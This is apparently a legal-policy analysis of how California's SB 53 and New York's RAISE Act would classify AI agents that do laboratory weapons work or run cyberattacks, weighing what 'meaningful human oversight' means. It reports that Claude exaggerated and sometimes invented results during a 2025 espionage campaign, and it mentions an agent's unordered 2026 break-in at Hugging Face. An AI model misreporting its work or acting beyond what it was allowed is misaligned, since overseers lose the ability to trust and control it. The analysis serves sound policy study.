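Quality is harder to judge, because good answers do not always lead to good work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a series of demanding laboratory tasks. Some could use language models and the internet, and the others only the internet. According to *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the trial, 5.2% of the people with models finished the core tasks, against 6.6% of the others. That is about four people against five, so the difference means nothing. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports signs of modest help with individual tasks. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the trial shows that a model can do well on written biology tests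 without getting a beginner to an expert's result.

The quality of an agent's work cannot be the only test, because an agent might label tubes as well as any professor without providing expert-level help.

The AI Security Institute uses a different measure for cyberattacks, based on the experience of the worker the model replaces. It calls a task "expert-level" if it typically requires at least ten years of experience, and apprentice-level if it requires less than one. For the man's agent, the measure would be how experienced a person he would have had to recruit to complete the same stage.

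This seems the best reading of the phrase. It fits the committee's concern that frontier models can do things that used to take an expert, and it gives developers something they can test. Quality still matters to some extent, since an agent that does an expert's task badly has not replaced the expert. A specialist in laboratory robots should count as an expert if the project needed one, even if that person knows nothing about weapons, because the acts require expert-level assistance in creating a weapon, not expertise in weapons.

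### Three hundred routine tasks

Now suppose the agent does three hundred small jobs over three weeks. It copies readings into tables, books time on instruments, has a robot label samples, repeats measurements and writes up each day's work. A new technician could do any of these. Much of the real technology is meant for similar work. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the builders want it to take over researchers' "most laborious, time-consuming tasks".

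If a court judged the three hundred jobs one at a time, none would be expert-level, and the developer would win on each one regardless of what the jobs amounted to together.

If the court judged the work as a whole, the answer would depend on who had run the project. If the man were a trained scientist who had written the list of jobs himself, the agent would have given him three weeks of a technician's labour, which is still not expert-level. But he might have typed one sentence about what he wanted and left the agent to draw up the list, choose the order, notice which results were wrong and change the plan. Each job would be as easy as before, but planning and running the project would be harder, and without the agent he would have needed someone who knew how to do that.

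The real projects support this distinction. Preparing any one of Ginkgo's mixtures takes little skill, and GPT-5 contributed by choosing which thousands to try and learning from the results. The agents in the RAND study often failed at handling data and working unattended, which suggests that keeping a long job on course is a separate skill. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, warns that agents may increasingly coordinate several tools "across end-to-end biological workflows". A developer that scored its model only on single steps could miss its ability to manage a whole workflow.

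The wording also supports judging the help across the whole process rather than step by step. The help must be with "the creation or release" of a weapon, and creation is the entire process. The bill's history supports this reading too. SB 53 once listed expert-level assistance among its "dangerous capabilities", and a capability belongs to a model, not to one step in one project. Nothing suggests that legislators meant to introduce a step-by-step test when they dropped that term.

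Judging a long project as a whole does not always make it expert-level, since three weeks of filing still requires no expertise. This leaves a gap in coverage when a trained scientist lacks only staff. GovAI points out that expert users can already test far more designs with an agent than without one. If the scientist supplies the designs and the agent only tests them, the agent's labour could contribute materially to a weapon and still fall outside the assistance category. This gap seems more serious than the doubt about whether acting counts as "assistance", because it does not depend on an implausible reading of the text.

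### Acting on public information

Suppose everything the man's agent used came from textbooks and journals. If it had been an adviser, the public-information exclusion might well have applied.

A developer could argue that the exclusion applies to agents too, because a model outputs only information. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 produced data files, and other people's machines did the physical work. If a textbook describes the same procedure, the developer could say, then the agent has output only information that was already public.

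One problem with this argument is that the exclusion covers risk *from* information, while most of the risk from the man's agent comes from work that he no longer has to do himself. Active Site's trial is good evidence that having information is different from being able to do the work. Every participant had internet access, and well over nine in ten still did not finish. An agent that could do the work would supply what they lacked.

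The files are also unlikely to be public "in a substantially similar form". A journal may describe a general procedure, but it does not contain instructions written for a particular robot and based on the previous day's results.

The reason for the exclusion supports the same conclusion. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened recommended focusing on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee explained that a search engine might lead someone to information about dangerous pathogens, whereas a frontier model can synthesise that information and guide the user. Even a model that only gives advice can therefore add something to public facts by combining them. An agent that does laboratory work adds much more, because a search engine can't do any of that work.

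The exclusion most likely does not apply to the work an agent does, though it could still apply to what the agent tells its user along the way. A developer assessing the man's agent could leave out a textbook explanation it gave him, but would have to count the stage it completed.

### Tools and robots between the model and the harm

GPT-5 relied on a design-checking program, Ginkgo's control software and a set of robots to make the protein. An agent working on weapons would need similar software and equipment. The exclusion for harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" is therefore relevant, but it applies only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

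A model's contribution to laboratory work can be material even if the engineers contributed more. Without GPT-5's designs, for example, Ginkgo's robots would have had nothing to make. A developer could still point out that most of the achievement in such a laboratory belongs to the engineers, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* gives some support to this view. According to the review, language models add flexible interfaces, access to knowledge and the ability to put plans together, but they "inherit rather than replace" the engineering requirements of an automated laboratory. That is probably right, but it does not help the developer much if the test is whether the model's contribution was material.

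The exclusion would apply to a laboratory that ran entirely on its own specialised software and used a frontier model only to write a summary at the end. Such a laboratory is possible, because automated laboratories existed before language models were used to run them. The review's example is A-Lab, which combined robots, databases and machine learning to make inorganic materials.

The Red Queen robot shows how a case could fall in between. If the man wrote the whole procedure himself and a frontier model only translated his English instructions into actions for the robot, the model's contribution would depend on what he could have done without it. It would be slight if he could easily have programmed the robot or done the work by hand, and material if he could have done neither.

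A harder problem arises when the agent runs one of the specialised biological design tools that RAND studied, and the dangerous part of the result comes from the tool. The tool's developer probably has no duties under either act, because the tool is too small and too specialised to be a frontier model. The frontier model's developer could say that its model only operated the tool. But these tools normally take expertise to operate, so operating one correctly may be exactly the help that the man needed, and on the best reading of "expert-level" it would count.

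The developer could then argue that the public-information exclusion applies, but this is probably wrong. A tool that handles only biology is arguably not general enough to be a "foundation model", so if anyone can download it, the developer could argue that its designs are already public from a source other than a foundation model. But a design that nobody has yet generated is not "publicly accessible" merely because the software that could generate it is, especially if the man could not have run that software himself.

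## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude: how much human direction is "meaningful"?

Where the assistance category does not apply, the other category that might is autonomous conduct, which requires that the model act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Neither act defines any of those words. A hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a useful test case because Anthropic's model Claude did most of the work, while human operators reserved a few decisions for themselves.

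### What the operators decided

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, just after California's legislature passed SB 53, so the bill's drafters could not have considered it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and warned affected organisations.

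Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and decided whether Claude should go from studying a target to breaking in, whether it could use stolen credentials to get further, and what data to take and keep. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that the operators made "perhaps 4-6" critical decisions per hacking campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. At its busiest, Claude made several requests a second, too many for anyone to follow live.

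In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described a larger human role. People had built the software that organised Claude's work, which Klein called the hardest part of the system. A human also reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude began testing them. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its claims. Klein said "you still need a human operator", though he thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

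Outside experts doubted parts of the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could check and that the techniques were all off the shelf. Klein replied that the company had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, pointed out that outsiders still did not know how often humans had to intervene. An article by heise, *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the whole thing "a marketing stunt". According to the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Anthropic had not explained how it linked the hackers to the Chinese government, and China's embassy in the United States denied involvement. Klein gave CyberScoop some reasons for the link, including overlaps with earlier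 Chinese operations.

Whether the campaign meets the definition depends heavily on how much the hackers did, not on who they were. The doubts about their role all suggest that they had to step in more often than Anthropic believes, which would put the campaign even further from having no meaningful human involvement.

Researchers cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* had found that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input. But in November 2026 Google described an attack that its analysts believe was the first with no human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion, as Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Most attackers still make some decisions themselves. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the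 2025 way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, with humans setting the targets and reviewing what the agents take.

Nothing published suggests that the 2025 campaign injured anyone or cost a billion dollars, so it would not have been a reportable catastrophe even if SB 53 had been in force. But an attack run the same way could do that much damage, and a developer would then have to decide whether the operators' involvement was "meaningful".

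### Three nouns and an adjective

Because the list follows the word "no", one kind of meaningful involvement is enough to take an agent's conduct out of the category. In ordinary English, "meaningful" applies to all three nouns in the list. A developer might argue that it applies only to "oversight", so that any intervention at all would be enough, but then a single keystroke would take the conduct out of the category.

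"Oversight" suggests watching work and being able to judge it. The operators mostly saw summaries of what Claude had done. That can still be oversight, since an architect who visits a building site once a week oversees the builders without seeing everything they do. But some of Claude's summaries were false, which weakens the oversight unless the overseer checks them.

An "intervention" changes what happens next. Refusing permission or sending work back would plainly qualify. Approval is less obvious, because it lets the agent do what it had proposed. But Claude waited for the operators' approvals, so they did affect what happened next. Choosing a target is harder to call an intervention, since it comes before any conduct to intervene in.

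"Supervision" overlaps with oversight but is closer to directing a worker by setting tasks and checking the results. Anthropic describes the operators as serving in "strategic supervisory roles", but writes in the same report that Claude carried out intrusions "with minimal human oversight". Both descriptions are fair in ordinary English, and Anthropic was not interpreting a statute. But a lawyer could quote the first phrase to argue that the campaign falls outside the autonomous-conduct category, or the second to argue that it falls inside.

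The share of the work a human does is a poor measure of whether their direction is "meaningful", because a manager who spends ten minutes a day approving a team's plans may control everything important the team does. It seems better to ask whether the human knew enough to make a real choice, and whether the agent would have acted differently if the human had chosen differently. A little direction should not be enough by itself. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the danger to the models' "ability to operate with minimal or no human prompting", which implies that the committee was concerned about models that need a little prompting as well as those that need none.

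The first of four people who might be behind an agent gives the initial order and leaves. This person exercises no meaningful oversight, and the attack Google described is probably an example. Somebody must have set that system up, and its code included a configuration file with instructions for a human user. If starting an agent counted as meaningful oversight, the category would cover only agents that did something nobody had asked for.

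Somebody who also picks the target has made a more serious decision, perhaps the most serious one morally. But if nobody checks on the agent again, that decision does not affect how the agent behaves when something unexpected happens, so picking the target seems to be an instruction rather than oversight.

The timing of human review matters, because a person who reads only the final report is too late if the harm has already happened. In the 2025 campaign, the last review came before the operators decided which data to take, so it could still affect that decision.

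Human supervision is most clearly meaningful when a person approves each stage and reads what they are approving. An operator who typed "continue" forty times without reading anything would not have meaningfully supervised the agent.

Even when a person really reviews each stage, an agent can work unsupervised between approvals, as Claude did for hours at a time. Suppose an agent has permission only to study a hospital's network, and shuts the hospital down while doing so. Its user approved the stage before and would have reviewed the stage after, but nobody oversaw the shutdown. Both acts apply the oversight test to the "conduct" that is a cyberattack or a listed crime, so a court could reasonably find that the shutdown had no meaningful oversight, even though the project as a whole did. The answer would be different if the user had read the plan and approved the shutdown.

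By this standard, the 2025 campaign as a whole probably falls outside the autonomous-conduct category, because the operators knew broadly what Claude had found and could have refused the next step. But this assumes the attackers' own oversight counts as meaningful.

### Whose oversight counts?

The operators checked Claude's work to make the attack succeed, and their reviews did nothing to protect the victims, so "meaningful human oversight" is an odd description of them in a law about safety. But a group of professionals did review Claude's findings during office hours, and it would be just as odd to say that nobody was supervising it.

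One possible reading is that oversight by any human counts, even a criminal. The other is that oversight counts only if the person providing it would try to stop the harm.

The wording favours the any-human reading, because the condition refers to "human" oversight without saying which human. In the next item, the control category, the drafters specified the model's "frontier developer or user". They could have written "oversight by its frontier developer" in the autonomous-conduct category if they meant that.

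The protective reading would also make the condition nearly redundant. A well-meaning person seldom supervises conduct that amounts to murder, extortion or a cyberattack, so if a criminal's supervision never counted, nearly every crime that a user committed through an agent would satisfy the condition automatically.

The bill's history supports the same view. In the July 2025 draft analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the condition on human intervention applied to crimes such as theft but not to cyberattacks, which counted whether or not a human was directing the model. The enacted condition applies to both, and Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, reads it that way. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* instead lists large attacks on infrastructure separately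 from harm done without meaningful oversight, which fits the July draft better than the act. Extending the condition to cyberattacks makes sense as a narrowing of the bill only if attackers' supervision counts, because otherwise the change achieved almost nothing.

The best textual argument for the protective reading comes from another part of the acts, which requires a large developer's framework to deal with the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The phrase appears in both the California text reproduced by AGORA and the New York State Senate's replacement bill. Those mechanisms exist to keep a model safe, so on this view "oversight" should have the same protective sense in the definition and would not include a spy checking the quality of the model's work.

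The consequences also favour it, at least for hacking. The Assembly committee warned in September that "malicious entities, including state-sponsored actors" could use AI to attack power grids. Under the any-human reading, an attack that did a billion dollars of damage to a grid would fall outside the autonomous-conduct category if the attackers had carefully approved each stage. The assistance category, which is limited to CBRN weapons, could not cover it either. Attackers could therefore keep the harm outside the definition by supervising the AI closely, which is hard to defend as policy.

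Drafters can avoid this problem by stating what human oversight is for, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does. Under that article, oversight of a high-risk AI system must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a hacker approving the next stage of an attack clearly isn't doing that. Neither American act states an equivalent aim, so Article 14 is more useful for showing how they could have been drafted than for interpreting them.

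The protective reading also has practical problems. Its test has to be whether the human would have wanted to stop the harm, because the campaign's operators could have stopped it at any of their decision points. If a hired security tester and a thief each gave an agent the same approvals at the same times, only the tester's agent would then count as supervised. Developers also can't test a future user's motives, though they can test how well a model works without approvals.

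Anthropic was also monitoring for misuse and eventually shut the campaign down, which is a clear case of protective oversight. A developer with good monitoring could therefore argue that its model never acts without meaningful oversight, and leave the risk out of its framework. But the framework is where the developer is supposed to describe such safeguards so that the public can judge them.

The any-human reading seems right on balance, though it produces a bad result for supervised cyberattacks. California courts could well still adopt the protective reading, because they must construe SB 53 liberally.

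### Malicious uses and malfunctions

One of California's legislative findings might seem to avoid the question of how much human direction is "meaningful". Finding (j), which mentions hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, attributes catastrophic risks to "both malicious uses and malfunctions". This could be read to mean that the assistance category covers misuse and the other two cover malfunctions. On that reading, a weapons agent that obeyed its malicious user would belong only to the assistance category, however long the user left it unattended.

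The committee's papers do not divide the categories so neatly. The September analysis takes its vocabulary from the *International AI Safety Report*. According to its summary, the report classes cyberattacks as malicious use, along with biological and chemical attacks, and loss of control as a malfunction. The definition, however, puts cyberattacks in the autonomous-conduct category, so that category must cover at least some attacks that a malicious human sets in motion.

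Finding (j) helps rule out the position that an agent has human oversight whenever it is carrying out some human's purpose. It doesn't settle whose oversight counts, because even under the less extreme any-human reading, the category still covers malicious use that nobody supervises, such as when a hacker starts an agent and walks away.

Other passages divide the risks differently. The July draft would have required developers to test for malfunctions, misuse and models evading control, as if evasion were separate from malfunction. The September analysis says frameworks explain whether risks come from "misuse or model evasion", and does not mention other malfunctions. The drafters seem to have used these terms as convenient descriptions of danger, so it would be unwise to treat them as headings for the three categories.

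Findings also carry less weight than definitions, and this one gives only examples of a "concern". New York's legislature left out both the examples and the mention of malicious uses and malfunctions. A New York court would have to borrow the distinction from California's findings. It might well do so, since New York copied the definition, but it wouldn't have to.

### The same question for a weapon

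Suppose again that the man has an automated laboratory and approves the agent's next batch each evening. If he reads the results and could change the plan, his supervision is meaningful. Under the any-human reading, his agent then falls outside the autonomous-conduct category, so only the assistance category could cover it. That category probably does if the agent is doing an expert's work.

If the man is a trained scientist who needs only a technician's labour, his evening reviews would leave the agent in neither category. If he stopped reading the results, the agent might move into the autonomous-conduct category, even though the work and the danger to everyone else stayed the same.

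Under the protective reading, his reviews would not count, because he wants the weapon to work. Both categories could then apply to an agent doing expert work, and the autonomous-conduct category might cover the technician's work too. In either case, the agent's conduct would still have to be a cyberattack or a listed crime.

The dispute affects only agents that a wrongdoer supervises. An agent left alone overnight has no meaningful oversight on either reading. Neither does an agent that nobody sent after its target, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes the lawsuit that followed from the break-in.

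The dispute also matters less before an incident than after one. A developer assessing a new model has to consider foreseeable uses, and it can't assume that every criminal will supervise the model carefully. If the model can finish a dangerous task without approvals, the developer should count the risk that somebody will let it. After harm has happened, the developer has to choose a category for its incident report, and the facts may be hard to establish. For example, it might be able to tell from its records that an approval came after nine minutes, but not whether anybody reviewed the model's work in that time.

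## A weapons task left to an agent: which crimes count

If a user gives an agent a weapons goal in the evening and goes to bed, nobody oversees its work until morning. The autonomous-conduct category then applies only if the agent carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Making a weapon of mass destruction is a serious crime for a human in both California and New York, but it is not on that list.

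### The weapons offences left off the list

California's main weapons offence is in section 11418 of its Penal Code. Under the text FindLaw reproduces, a person who makes, develops or possesses a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority faces 4, 8 or 12 years in prison. The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone was hurt or that the person planned to use the weapon. Using one against people can bring a life sentence. Counsel Stack's *California § 11418* dates the last amendment to 2011. In its findings, reproduced in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 11416*, the legislature considered it necessary to punish possession and manufacture as well as use.

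New York has six offences for possessing or using a chemical or biological weapon. None covers manufacture, but someone who makes a weapon will normally possess it. Possession counts under these offences only if the person intends to hurt somebody. The least serious offence, in FindLaw's *Penal Law § 490.37*, covers possessing an agent from an official list in circumstances that show an intent to kill or seriously injure. The next, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 490.40*, covers any chemical or biological weapon, but the person must intend to kill or seriously injure more than two people, or at least one person for a terrorist purpose. The most serious, in the New York State Senate's *Section 490.45*, is a class A-I felony, the same class as second-degree murder.

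Two of the three offences for using these weapons do not require a victim either. The lowest, in FindLaw's *Penal Law § 490.47*, requires only a release that shows depraved indifference to human life and creates a grave risk of death or serious injury. The middle one, in FindLaw's *Penal Law § 490.50*, requires a terrorist purpose and an intent to kill or seriously injure. The highest, in FindLaw's *Penal Law § 490.55*, requires the release to have killed or seriously injured someone. The definitions for these offences, also on FindLaw, treat a device that releases dangerous radiation as a chemical weapon.

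Under the current wording, making the weapon is not enough to bring the man's agent within the autonomous-conduct category, but it could have been if the legislatures had listed these offences. It would not have mattered whether the work was expert-level or who released the weapon afterwards. The first version of the RAISE Act came close to this with its much broader class of crimes.

The agent might still commit a listed crime while working on the weapon, for example by breaking into a laboratory's computers. The deaths would then have to arise from "a single incident" involving that crime. If the agent used the laboratory's machines to make the weapon, the break-in would surely be part of the same incident. A petty theft two months earlier would be much harder to connect to the deaths.

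### The same four words in two states

SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act each referred to their own state's criminal code. The current definition, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and the California text that AGORA reproduces, does not name a code. Courts in each state will presumably apply their own criminal law, even to an attack outside the state, because a developer has to assess the risk before anyone knows where an attack will happen. If so, the same definition covers different conduct in the two states.

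Assault shows this most clearly. California defines it as "an unlawful attempt, coupled with a present ability," to commit a violent injury, so nobody has to be hurt, according to FindLaw's *Penal Code § 240*. In *People v. Chance* (2008), the defendant was hiding from a sheriff's officer behind a trailer. His gun was pointed away from the officer and had no round in the firing chamber. The California Supreme Court held that he had the present ability to injure the officer, because he had the means to strike on that occasion and was in a position to do so.

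New York's assault offences, in article 120 of its Penal Law, generally require an injury, so they exclude some failed attacks that count as assault in California. A person who puts others in grave danger without hurting them may instead be guilty of reckless endangerment, a separate offence in the same article (FindLaw, *Penal Law § 120.25*). Recklessly causing a physical injury is third-degree assault in New York, but recklessness is not enough for assault in California. In *People v. Williams* (Brown, 2001), the California Supreme Court held that the attacker must know the facts that make an injury the probable and direct result.

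On theft, the two states differ mainly in vocabulary. New York calls the general crime larceny and treats extortion as one way of committing it. The word "theft" appears in the names of narrower offences such as identity theft, so a developer could argue that only those count. A New York court would be unlikely to accept this, because the legislature must have meant the word to cover ordinary stealing.

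Counsel Stack's *California § 187* defines murder in California as an unlawful killing "with malice aforethought". New York's second-degree murder, in the version on FindLaw, includes killing intentionally, killing through depraved indifference to human life, and causing a death during certain other crimes, such as robbery or arson. Under Public.Law's *Penal Code section 189*, a murder committed with a weapon of mass destruction is first-degree murder in California. That rule only sets the degree of a murder, so a death caused by such a weapon is murder only if there was malice. Neither state includes making a weapon among the crimes that can turn an unintended death into murder.

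### What the imagined human knows and wants

Murder requires intention, knowledge or recklessness as well as a killing. Whether a language model has such mental states is disputed. The words "if the conduct had been committed by a human" let a court avoid that question, but the court still has to decide what the imagined human knew and wanted.

The hypothetical human in the definition must have some mental state, because a person who acted with nothing in mind could never commit murder, and listing murder in the definition would be pointless. A court also cannot simply assume whatever mental state the crime requires, as the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 seemed to allow, because almost any fatal accident could then be murder.

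A better approach is to imagine a person who received the agent's instructions, had the same information, and took the same steps. This person would share the agent's goals only as far as the instructions and steps reveal them, so plans the user hid from the agent would not count. Juries already infer people's intentions from this kind of evidence, and an agent's logs may give them more of it than they usually get.

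Suppose the man tells his agent that the finished product is harmless and asks it to release some as a test. A human assistant who believed the same lie would not be a murderer, although the man would be. The lie would probably keep the agent's conduct out of the autonomous-conduct category. It would not affect whether the assistance category applies, because that category has no mental element.

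The case is harder when the agent knows people may die but is not trying to kill them. Suppose the man wants an office building closed for a month and leaves the method to the agent. The agent chooses a dangerous release, records that people will probably be inside, and goes ahead.

In California, malice can be express, meaning a deliberate intention to kill, or implied (Public.Law, *Penal Code section 188*). The leading case on implied malice, the California Supreme Court's *People v. Knoller*, concerned a woman whose two large dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents in which they had threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. The trial judge had required her to know that death was highly probable, while the Court of Appeal had held that awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough. The Supreme Court rejected both tests and required awareness that her conduct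 endangered another person's life.

The act itself must also involve a high degree of probability of death, whatever the defendant believed (Liu 2023, *People v. Reyes*). *People v. Pierce*, a later Court of Appeal decision, applies the same test. The defendant does not need to have a particular victim in mind (*People v. Taylor*, California Supreme Court).

If the release was likely enough to kill, a human who knew what the agent knew would probably have implied malice, because that person would have gone ahead despite knowing that people were in danger. This kind of murder requires that knowledge but not a goal of killing, so it would not matter that the goal was only to close the building.

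A frontier model's wide knowledge makes implied malice easier to find, because an expert would recognise dangers that a layperson would miss. But a model may not have considered a fact while working, even if it could state that fact when asked. The agent in the example wrote the danger down, so there is little doubt that it took the danger into account. Without such a record, a court would have to decide whether the imagined human had the fact in mind, and there seems to be no settled way to do that.

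New York's law is harder to apply because the agent did not intend to kill, so a prosecutor charging an imagined human in its place would have to rely on depraved indifference. New York's highest court treats this as a separate mental state, in addition to recklessness. In *People v. Maldonado* (2014), quoted in Alexi's *What is depraved indifference murder?*, the court describes it as "an utter disregard for the value of human life". A person with this mental state does not care whether anyone is hurt.

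The answer to that question depends on more than knowledge, because two people can know about the same danger and care about it differently. If the agent took no notice of the people inside, a court could reasonably find utter disregard. If it sent a warning, waited an hour and then went ahead although some lights were still on, the imagined human looks reckless but perhaps not depraved. Open Casebook's *Involuntary Homicide Part I* classifies recklessly causing a death as second-degree manslaughter, which is not on the list.

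The agent might still fall within the category in New York, because a release that killed some people would almost certainly injure others, and injuring them recklessly would be assault. The same conduct could therefore qualify as murder in California and assault in New York.

### Five endings to the same task

The first four rows of the table assume that the man's agent does expert-level work, knows what the weapon is for, and works unsupervised. The last row covers an agent doing ordinary research.

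| What happens | Assistance category | Autonomous-conduct category | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes and releases the weapon, and people die | Applies | Applies | "assistance"; "murder" |
| The same, but the only harm is property loss above $1 billion | Applies | Usually does not apply, though it may in California if people were in reach | "property"; "assault" |
| The agent makes the weapon and a human releases it | Applies | Probably does not apply | "creation or release"; "murder" |
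| Someone stops the agent before release | Applies to the risk | Applies to the risk if the agent would have released the weapon | "risk" |
| A research agent releases something dangerous by accident | Does not apply | Usually does not apply, though it may in New York if the agent was reckless | "weapon"; "assault" |

### The agent makes and releases the weapon

An imagined human who knew the man's purpose and released the weapon to carry it out would be killing intentionally, which is murder in both states. If 51 people were seriously injured and nobody died, the conduct would be assault in both. Because the substance does its harm by physically reaching people, a developer would have a weak defence in arguing that something invisible does not apply the "force" that California's assault law requires.

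The assistance category probably applies too, though it is the less certain of the two here because the agent left the man nothing to do. A ruling that the agent replaced him rather than assisted him would not help the developer, because the deaths would still bring the agent within the autonomous-conduct category.

### The only loss is property

If the agent instead uses the weapon to ruin crops and causes more than $1 billion in damage, the assistance category still applies, because property damage alone can meet the threshold. The autonomous-conduct category normally does not apply, because the agent has committed none of the listed crimes. Nobody is dead or injured, and ruining crops is not theft. If the agent had threatened the attack and collected that much in ransom, that would be extortion.

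This is an odd result, because an agent that caused the same loss by wiping a company's computers would probably have committed a cyberattack, a term neither act defines. The legislatures covered the destruction of property by computer but not by other means. California's weapons law does not have this gap, because section 11418 has separate offences for weapons attacks on the food supply or drinking water, on livestock and crops, and on natural resources such as beaches and wildlife.

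The gap matters most when the user is a trained scientist who needs only routine labour. If the scientist left an agent to do that work and then release the weapon on farmland, neither category would cover the agent, even if the attack caused billions of dollars in damage.

The intended victims might also escape. Suppose the agent releases the weapon in a busy office district, an alarm gets everybody out in time, and contamination of the buildings causes more than $1 billion in losses. This is probably assault in California. *People v. Chance* describes an old case in which a man came within eight feet of his victim with a raised hatchet, and the victim ran into the next room and locked the door. That was an assault, although the man never swung the hatchet.

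Under New York law, the release is not assault because nobody has been injured, and the RAISE Act does not list attempted murder or reckless endangerment. The same attack would therefore fall within the autonomous-conduct category in California but not in New York. If the agent had good reason to believe the district was empty, the attack would probably fall outside the category in California too, because a human in the agent's place would not know the facts that make the release an assault.

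### A human releases the weapon

If the agent makes the weapon overnight and the man releases it the next day, the assistance category easily applies. It covers help with the "creation or release" of a weapon, so help with creation alone is enough.

The agent's own conduct was making a weapon, which is not a listed crime. It would fall within the autonomous-conduct category only if a court treated helping with a murder as murder, as California does with people. Liu confirms that someone who aids another person's life-endangering act can be guilty of murder even without intending a death. The helper must know that the other person means to commit the act and that it endangers life, intend to help, and consciously disregard the danger. A human who made the weapon knowing the man's plan could well meet all four conditions. A lawyer could then argue that the agent's conduct, if a human had done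 it, "would constitute the crime of murder".

The earlier texts mentioned complicity separately, and the removal of that mention counts against this argument. If "murder" already included helping a murderer, removing complicity would have changed very little. The drafters more likely meant the autonomous-conduct category to cover what a model does itself.

A lawyer could also argue, without relying on complicity, that making the weapon was itself the killing. In *People v. Reyes*, a 15-year-old boy cycled with fellow gang members to the edge of a rival gang's territory, where one of them shot a driver. The court held that the boy's own acts were too remote to have caused the death, because creating a dangerous situation is not enough. The agent contributed much more, since nobody would have died without the weapon. But the man still had to decide to release it, and calling the agent the killer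 seems to stretch the word.

The autonomous-conduct category therefore probably does not apply. This matters little when the agent's work is expert-level, because the assistance category covers that work. But if the agent did only a technician's work and a trained scientist released the weapon, neither category would apply, regardless of how many people died.

### Someone stops the agent before release

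Even if the police find the finished weapon before anyone releases it and nobody is hurt, a developer assessing the model must consider what such an agent could do if nobody stopped it, because the definition concerns risk. Both categories cover the risk if the agent was going to release the weapon itself, but probably only the assistance category does if it was going to hand the weapon to the man.

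This makes the absence of attempted crimes from the list less important than it looks. Developers have to assess the risk of a completed attack, so they don't need attempted murder to be listed. After a real attack, an attempted murder that injured many people would usually count as assault in both states. The omission matters mainly when an attack damages property but the people escape, as in the office district.

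In California, the agent might have committed assault before the police arrived. A court could find that it had a present ability to injure if the weapon was in place among its intended victims and the agent could have released it at once, but not if the weapon was still in a laboratory across town. Neither case would be assault in New York. The difference between the states has little practical effect because, without harm, there is normally no critical safety incident to report.

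A developer might argue that the attack's failure shows the risk is not material. That argument is stronger if the developer's own monitoring flagged the work within minutes, since that is some evidence that its safeguards work. If the attack was stopped because a neighbour happened to call the police, its failure is no such evidence, and the developer would find it very hard to call the next attack unforeseeable.

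### A research agent releases something by accident

Suppose a vaccine laboratory leaves an agent to run experiments overnight, and the agent releases a dangerous pathogen by mistake. The assistance category does not apply, because in ordinary English a weapon is something people make or use to cause harm, and vaccine research does not create one.

The criminal codes make it less clear what counts as a biological weapon. New York's weapons article defines one as "any biological agent, toxin, vector, or delivery system or combination thereof", which could include a culture in a hospital laboratory. California's equivalent, on FindLaw, includes "restricted biological agents" as well as weaponised ones. Each definition applies only to its own article. Courts should not use them to interpret SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because much ordinary medical research would then count as weapons work.

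The autonomous-conduct category also does not cover an honest mistake, because a human researcher who had no idea anything was wrong would not be guilty of murder or assault in either state. It makes a difference if the agent noticed the problem, for example if it detected a failing seal, logged that the pathogen might escape, and carried on to finish by morning.

In California, the accident could be murder only if the failing seal made death highly probable, which would be hard to show. Assault would be no easier to show, because the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 915. Simple Assault* (2025), a standard jury instruction, requires an act that would "directly and probably" result in force to a person. A leak that might happen does not fit that wording well. California's act would therefore probably not cover the accident as either murder or assault.

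New York's act might cover a reckless accident. The state's criminal law defines recklessness as ignoring a known risk, and a person who recklessly injures somebody commits assault. A little strangely, the accident would then fall within the category more clearly because of the people the pathogen injured than because of the people it killed, whose deaths would be manslaughter. New York would also have covered reckless accidents by copying a list from California, where the list does not cover them.

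An ordinary fatal malfunction fits neither category, which is surprising given that California's findings mention malfunctions. The duty to report a loss of control may not cover it either, because an agent that makes a mistake while following its instructions has not obviously escaped anyone's control.

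## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: conduct that nobody ordered

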